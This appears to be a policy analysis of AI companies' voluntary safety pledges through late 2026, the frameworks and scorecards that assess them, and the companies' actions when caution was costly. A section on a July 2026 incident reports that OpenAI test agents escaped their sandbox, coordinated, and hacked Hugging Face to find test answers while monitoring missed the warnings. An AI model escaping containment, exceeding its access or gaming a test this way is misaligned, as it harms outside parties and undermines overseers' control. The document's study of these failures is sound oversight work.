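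The White House pledge of 2023 contained eight commitments. The companies said they would have their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect unreleased weights. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to research risks to society and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, though a company might build such AI for profit anyway.

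The promise to publish reports on models was the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. But the pledge set no deadlines and named no capability at which a company had to stop. It also covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so a company could keep releasing models no more powerful than those without doing anything it had pledged. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

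In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

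The Seoul promise was a large advance on 2023 because it included a deadline and a real sacrifice. The deadline had some effect, since Meta published its first framework that February and xAI published a draft. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether it had crossed them, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. What a company must do under the Seoul promise therefore depends almost entirely on the framework it wrote.

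### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A framework is a set of if-then rules. Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons sets the threshold at a model that would significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability, and its executives decide what the results mean. If a model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds filters that block dangerous requests and answers, lets only vetted users bypass them, pays outsiders to find ways round them, and tightens security against theft. It first applied these protections, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

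The weakest step is deciding what the tests mean. Anthropic (2026) admitted, when it announced its new policy, that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A less careful company could read the same results as permission to go ahead, and outsiders would find it hard to prove it wrong.

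Companies revise their frameworks often, so the date of a version matters when comparing them.

| Company and version | Main dangers covered | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, AI that automates research | Keep its existing weapons protections or better ones, and publish regular reports on all these risks |
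| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Have safeguards before releasing a "High" capability model, and during development for a "Critical" one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Tighten security against theft, and review a case for the model's safety before release |
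| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud, and chemical and biological weapons | Withhold a "high" risk model, and stop developing a "critical" one if it cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons and other malicious use, loss of control | Release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

These frameworks cover the threats to economies and governments unevenly. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's February version concerned fraud, elections or cyberattacks on banks. Anthropic leaves those mostly to other policies, such as its rules for users. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. A strong safety framework may therefore offer little assurance about the misuse that worries a central bank or an election official.

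To guard against a company's own leaders misusing its AI, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff may use very powerful models. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Its plan for itself includes keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

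xAI's threshold is the easiest to check because it is a number. But the result depends on which requests the company includes in the test, and 1 in 20 may not be low enough. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise in any of these documents. The company said its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the pause covered both development and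 deployment and would begin if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

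Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic made clear in an April amendment that it can still pause voluntarily.

Anthropic replaced the old rule with promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them in public. It called these goals public targets, not hard commitments. It also said it would seek outside reviews of some reports.

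Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that government action had been slow, and that a single company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

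Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, that many outsiders who followed the company closely agreed, and that some now thought no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic did not break the promise in the narrow sense. It published the change and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors went ahead, had not yet arisen. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company has a strong reason not to pause. If the company can withdraw the promise when it expects such a reason to arise, outsiders should treat it as a statement of current intentions. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which it could not amend by itself. It can argue that those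 commitments let each company set its own thresholds, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with their promise not to build a model whose risks the company cannot control.

Even so, such promises can change what a company builds before anyone tests whether it would keep them. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against weapons requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The claim about filters is the company's own account, but the other companies' adoption of similar frameworks is a matter of public record.

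### When rivals do not follow

Other companies had already allowed themselves similar flexibility. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a looser clause. The company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not say what evidence it would need or promise to announce a change.

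Meta's version had a less obvious allowance, because its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model added nothing unique.

Anthropic's old promise was also conditional. From October 2024, its policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 version has a comparable procedure for cases where the danger from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by its rivals' behaviour. The board and the trust must explicitly approve, and the company must explain how it compared itself with its competitors.

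These clauses are more than loopholes, because a company can use them to warn rivals that it will drop its own restraint if they cheat. But the clauses can also lower everyone's standards. Suppose one developer releases a model with almost no safeguards. A second relaxes its rules but stays slightly better, and a third then sets its rules by comparison with both. Each may be following its own policy, yet all three end up close to the standard of the worst. OpenAI's check on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI carries out that check itself.

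Readers and rival companies should therefore check who must approve a change and whether the company must announce it. By that standard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are much better than Google DeepMind's, although none lets an outsider veto a change.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has no if-then rules of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by Musk's SpaceX) signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not. The accord's full title refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

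The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
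- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a developer's monitoring system misses some dangerous requests, the internal team should notice, and if it doesn't, the outside auditor should. The board committee must then make sure the company repairs the system. But if the directors decide the repair can wait until after a product launch, the accord provides no penalty. None of its layers gives a public authority the power to overrule them, a power that proved essential at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

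Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their tests, and the accord's language about unintended hacking follows from these malfunctions. The general controls on cyber risk should also cover criminals who use a model to hack, but the accord does not specify what a company must do about them.

Reactions differed mainly over whether the accord was enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Dario Amodei signed but stressed that the accord was only "a start". According to Duball, he said AI had "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also called the accord a start.

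Londono, at Cato, had reason to see the accord as a step towards a common standard, since it gives six competitors the same basic oversight structure. But the six tests also support the objection by Wheeler, at Brookings, that the companies control that structure, because each writes its own controls, hires its own auditor and relies on its own directors to judge the result. The two views are compatible, since a company can have all the right committees and still set itself an easy standard.

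### What the signers have done since

The government soon added some supervision. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". By mid-October the force had told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

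The accord itself had no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. The deadlines are a clear improvement, but a reluctant company could meet them without doing much.

| Deadline | What each company promised | The least it could do and still comply |
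|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Give an existing team a new title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Sign a contract, since the audit has no finishing date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Set distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write undemanding standards |
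| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Try to hold the meeting and fail |

The word "aim" comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies accepted the dates, but none had arrived when the White House announced them, so the announcement doesn't show whether the companies have kept their promises. All the promises remain voluntary.

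Three of the signers are also planning an industry body that could have more lasting effects than the accord. It would be modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, published the day before the accord. The companies had first wanted federal oversight. They are now going ahead without it and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

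One weakness of the companies' own frameworks is that a developer can rewrite its standard alone. A shared body could fix this, but it would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervisor, so its founding companies could still agree to weaken the rules.

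## Measuring whether voluntary promises have been kept

The deadlines six companies accepted in December 2026 have not arrived, so evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises must come from earlier pledges. Researchers have studied the 2023 White House pledge most closely. Seven companies signed it that July, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on public evidence up to the end of 2024.

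### From a promise to a score

The pledge contained eight commitments, most of them too vague to judge simply as kept or broken. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, not news reports or leaks, showed that it did what the question described.

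The team assessed 16 companies on 30 questions each, making 480 judgements in total. Two researchers made each judgement separately. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring was reasonably consistent, but about a quarter of the judgements were open to dispute.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract and 53.3% in the body of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has full marks on this measure in one of the paper's tables, which would raise the average to 23%, but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero.

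Anthropic's score shows how the points add up.

| Commitment | Points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 of 3 | It described tests by its staff and by outside experts |
| Share information about risks | 4 of 4 | It belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and gave a US government institute access to new models |
| Protect model weights | 2 of 3 | It did not state that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
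| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | It ran a reward scheme that covered ways round its safeguards |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | It made no such models, so it got the points by default |
| Report on its models | 7 of 7 | It published their abilities, limits and safety tests |
| Research risks to society | 2 of 4 | The researchers found no evidence on privacy or on giving safety teams real authority |
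| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses on using Claude were too narrow to count |

That makes 24 points out of 30, or 80%. But the method asks seven questions about public reporting and three about protecting model weights, so public reporting counts more than twice as much. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Anthropic's score is 77%. Leaving out the four points it got by default also gives 77%, or 20 out of 26. A reader who cares mainly about misuse might count only the first four commitments in the table. Anthropic scores 11 out of 12 on those, or 92%, because it lost most of its points on other matters, such as education.

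Other companies fare much worse under that last weighting.

| Company | All 30 questions equal | Eight commitments equal | Only the 12 questions closest to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 92% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 58% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 50% |
| IBM | 53% | 44% | 17% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The 16 companies average about 36% on those 12 questions. Even this slightly overstates their record, since every company got one of the 12 points just for joining a consortium run by the US government. Their record on the promises that matter most for keeping AI away from criminals is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

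### What a public record can miss

These scores measure what companies disclose, and a company may do more or less than it says. It may guard its weights well and say nothing, because details of its defences would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so companies could stay silent about the others without breaking their word. Still, for each of the three points on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so some disclosure seems compatible with security.

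Good documentation can also earn a company points despite bad practice, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company undermined it elsewhere. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

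Vague wording makes this worse. The signers promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a scheme could arguably comply while excluding many problems with the models themselves. He said the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out ways of getting a model to help with misuse. He also thought Meta did not test whether its models could copy themselves, which the pledge specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a step towards self-copying. An outsider reading the pledge can't easily tell whether that is enough.

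Even a complete record of what companies did would not show what the pledge achieved, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that stayed out, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. Some of the work clearly began before the pledge. When the Brennan Center asked for progress reports, Amazon (2025) wrote that it was continuing to invest in AI safety in line with the pledge, and Google wrote that it was building on work it had started in 2014.

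The differences between signers are also inconclusive. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and non-members 41%. The second gap would support the case for self-regulation if the forum's work caused it, and the forum does publish guidance on safety frameworks. But its six members were also the leading developers of frontier models, so they had the most reason to test them and the most staff to write about it.

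### Other scorecards and why they disagree

Four other scorecards cover overlapping topics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere produced *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at the non-profit SaferAI, grades the documents companies wrote to meet those promises.

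| Scorecard | What it covers | Method | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice at nine companies | Seven experts grade evidence on 37 indicators | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, two Chinese companies D−, three companies F |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | What developers disclose | Researchers score published information | An average of 40 out of 100 |
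| The Midas Project | The Seoul promises of 16 companies | The group grades each company's policy | Ten fell short on at least one part, and the best grade was B− |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Researchers score 65 weighted criteria | From 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |

The AI Safety Index is the most current, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the hardest to check. Companies could answer a survey to add information that they had not published. Each of the seven experts decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can recalculate the result as we did with Anthropic's 80%. Two of the experts founded organisations that campaign on AI, and the institute wants the grades to put pressure on companies. None of this makes the grades wrong, but they are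 informed opinions about safety in general, including matters such as military contracts, so a company could get a poor grade without breaking any promise.

Developers have responded to the transparency index by disclosing more, at least for a time. The average score was 37 in October 2023, when researchers searched for public information themselves, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six months later, when they asked developers to submit their own reports, the average rose to 58. By 2025 it had fallen to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Part of the fall in the average came from the researchers changing some of the questions and adding companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

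How well companies appear to have kept their Seoul promises depends on how demanding the test is. The easiest test is whether a company published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted 20 signers, up from the original 16, and found that 12 of them, or 60%, had published one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes two of the other eight as partial cases in its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project judged that only six of the original 16, or 38%, had publicly met every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline. The median score for the quality of the frameworks was 18%.

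That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop good practice. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing feature from each of its rivals would score only 54%, though that is still triple the typical company's score. Most of the companies used wording such as "may consider" for important steps, which lets a company do nothing and still keep its promise. The researchers acknowledged that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

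The scorecards' rankings match more closely at the top than in the middle. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in the White House study, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ranking. Google DeepMind clearly beat Meta in the AI Safety Index, but Meta scored a point higher in SaferAI's ranking. The results differ because Stelling and colleagues, who rated the companies for SaferAI, looked only at the frameworks, in which Meta made firmer commitments, while the institute's experts who graded the AI Safety Index also considered research and actual testing. SaferAI's ranking is therefore more useful to a buyer or official who wants to know what a company has committed to, and the AI Safety Index is a better guide to its conduct.

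Neither can replace checking a company's conduct against a specific promise. Stelling and colleagues give one clear example of a breach. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

### Promises that change before anyone checks them

A company that is about to miss its own standard can sometimes change the standard. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments across successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed meaningfully, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. Counting these additions, the weakened, removed or moved commitments account for just under half of all changes.

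Zhu checked whether a company's own account of a revision would tell a reader that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of these changes, it would not. Companies left fewer than half of those out entirely and only hinted at the rest in general terms, for example by saying that they had made their safeguards less prescriptive. They failed to clearly disclose 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

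Google DeepMind originally set a threshold for AI that sped up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. A revision dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. It later made this optional, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned it.

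Zhu relied on AI models to do much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. Different models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less closely on whether the company had announced the change properly, so the finding on weakening is more reliable than the 64% figure. Anthropic has marked every change in five of its seven revisions, so anyone willing to read those five can see what changed. It did not do this for its largest revision, in which it dropped its promise to pause.

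### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments: to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it, share methods with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public. The accord set no targets and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies.

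A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used the signers' own reports to assess how they had done. Companies had three chances to report. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times. On average, companies that responded addressed only about two-thirds of the commitments.

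The senator's letter probably got the best response because a senator can call hearings and propose laws. Companies were much less forthcoming on the accord's own website, even though they had promised to be open with the public.

The answers also varied in quality. Google gave Warner details of its election information panels and of a €25 million contribution to fact-checking. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center described its security, testing and watermarks at some length but never mentioned elections.

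The Brennan Center took every claim at face value because it had no way of checking most of them. An outsider could confirm that Google's panels existed, but could not find out how many deceptive videos a platform had missed or whether a company's internal assessment of its model was any good. The companies had not agreed on common measures, so readers could not compare progress across platforms. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI content had changed a major election in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked, since a lack of harm could have had other causes.

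Testing the companies' products is a better way to assess their safeguards than reading their letters. When the Brennan Center later ran such tests, in 2026, some chatbots still produced deceptive election images. The center has also proposed that signers of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, so that no company chooses its own auditor.

### The promises companies keep

The White House study offers the best comparison between kinds of promise, because it applies one method to all of them.

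| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Almost nothing, since it is also advertising |
| Join a body that develops safety standards | 16 of 16 | Little, since membership was enough |
| State what customers must not use the model for | 15 of 16 | Little, and it may protect the company in a dispute |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 of 16 | Money, but it can improve products and attract staff |
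| Test for all the dangers the pledge listed | 2 of 16 | Specialist staff and time before a launch |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Some control over secrets and timing |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Money and staff time |

Companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or good for business. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that developers that sell mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest, perhaps because those customers ask for information before they buy. Similarly, in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best marks for sharing information and their worst for plans to control much more powerful AI.

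Some of the pattern comes from the method. Promises that cost little to keep tend to be promises to publish, which a study of public documents will find easily, but such a study may miss an excellent security programme. Yet companies averaged just 34% on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, and half of them scored zero. Secrecy can't explain that result, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Cost doesn't explain everything either, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which a rich company could do for very little money.

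The most expensive promise to keep in these documents is to stop developing a model that is too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A scorecard that counts only broken promises will leave out those that companies withdraw.

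## Looking at what companies did when caution was costly

We learn little about whether a company is careful when it keeps a promise that costs it little, because a careless company would probably keep it too. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and that all of the careful companies and nine in ten of the careless ones would publish a list of banned uses. Seeing the list then raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to only about 53%. Now suppose that four in five careful companies, but only one in five careless ones, would delay a valuable product over a safety concern. Seeing the delay raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

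This works only if the cost is real. A delay costs little if the company lacks the computers to serve more customers, and it may benefit the company by winning good publicity or heading off a law. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was clearly expensive, but the costs in the other cases from 2026 are harder to estimate.

### Models that companies held back or weakened

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on sale, which it had not done before. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only members of a new consortium, Project Glasswing, could use it. The members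 included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and they were meant to repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool.

Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model, but it had other models to sell, and the announcement advertised its technology to some of the world's largest companies. A sceptic could call the decision good marketing. It still gave defenders a head start over publicly available models, though of about five months at most, because by 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which was better at hacking.

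Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later extended the project to about 150 new organisations and limited the next Mythos models to vetted users. US export controls also restricted Mythos 5 for part of that time, so the April decision is the clearer example of a company restraining itself.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that did not sign the White House Accord, made a different sacrifice in October when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The new model fails twice as often as it would have (19% instead of 9.5%), but that may not matter much to a criminal who can try again.

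Removing the material made sense because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and did so on 4 November. Users can switch off a filter on a downloaded model, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it. A skilled group could do that, but a casual criminal probably couldn't. Moonshot seems to have lost little commercially. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a broad index of ability on 3 December. Moonshot's decision is good evidence that a developer can give up some dangerous ability and stay competitive. We don't know whether Moonshot would have removed the material if doing so had meant losing its lead.

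### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failure of 2026 happened in July, during a safety test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well several models could hack. It had cut them off from the internet and intended most of them to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online, cooperated with each other and broke into other companies' systems to find the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune (2026) adds that they got into four accounts at four outside services.

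OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The security team began dealing with an outage that the agents had caused, and fixed some of the weaknesses |
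| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents regained access to the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they made the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to act after the first sighting, and about two weeks after the June alarm. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their importance. The company already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It later concluded that its improved version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

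Caution would have taken money and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a company using this monitoring could do about one-sixth less of that work. Stopping the test in June would also have delayed OpenAI in learning what its models could do, which it needed to know to choose safeguards for their release.

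Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time, and the two employees said no new security measures followed. Independent researchers also told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws in its systems, including some that exposed customers' conversations.

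OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every report seriously and acted immediately when researchers reported flaws, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation. The emails are strong evidence that executives heard a general warning and prioritized the schedule. They don't show that anyone foresaw this attack, or that the measures the two employees wanted would have prevented it.

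Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said it should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). On 26 August the company published a 37-page report that included the missed warnings and conceded that some should have led to an earlier response. A company concerned only with its reputation would have disclosed less. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period began after the May sighting and the June alarm, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own explanation of why its staff missed them.

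Although the break-in was a malfunction, the investigation produced some mildly reassuring evidence about misuse. OpenAI's protections for customers were much stronger than those in its tests, and it found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems it runs on. But stopping misuse requires many of the same things as stopping a malfunction. Someone has to notice strange activity, tell the right people and have the authority to halt profitable work. An employee or intruder who wanted to misuse an unreleased model in June would have found the same gaps in monitoring.

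### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first slowed down in response to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Under the new rules, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, whereas in June they had let the work continue.

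The monitoring is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes. OpenAI says it has tried to reduce this risk in training. It also said it would not charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic, by contrast, said it did not need to slow down, but within a month its chief executive was urging the whole industry to slow down.

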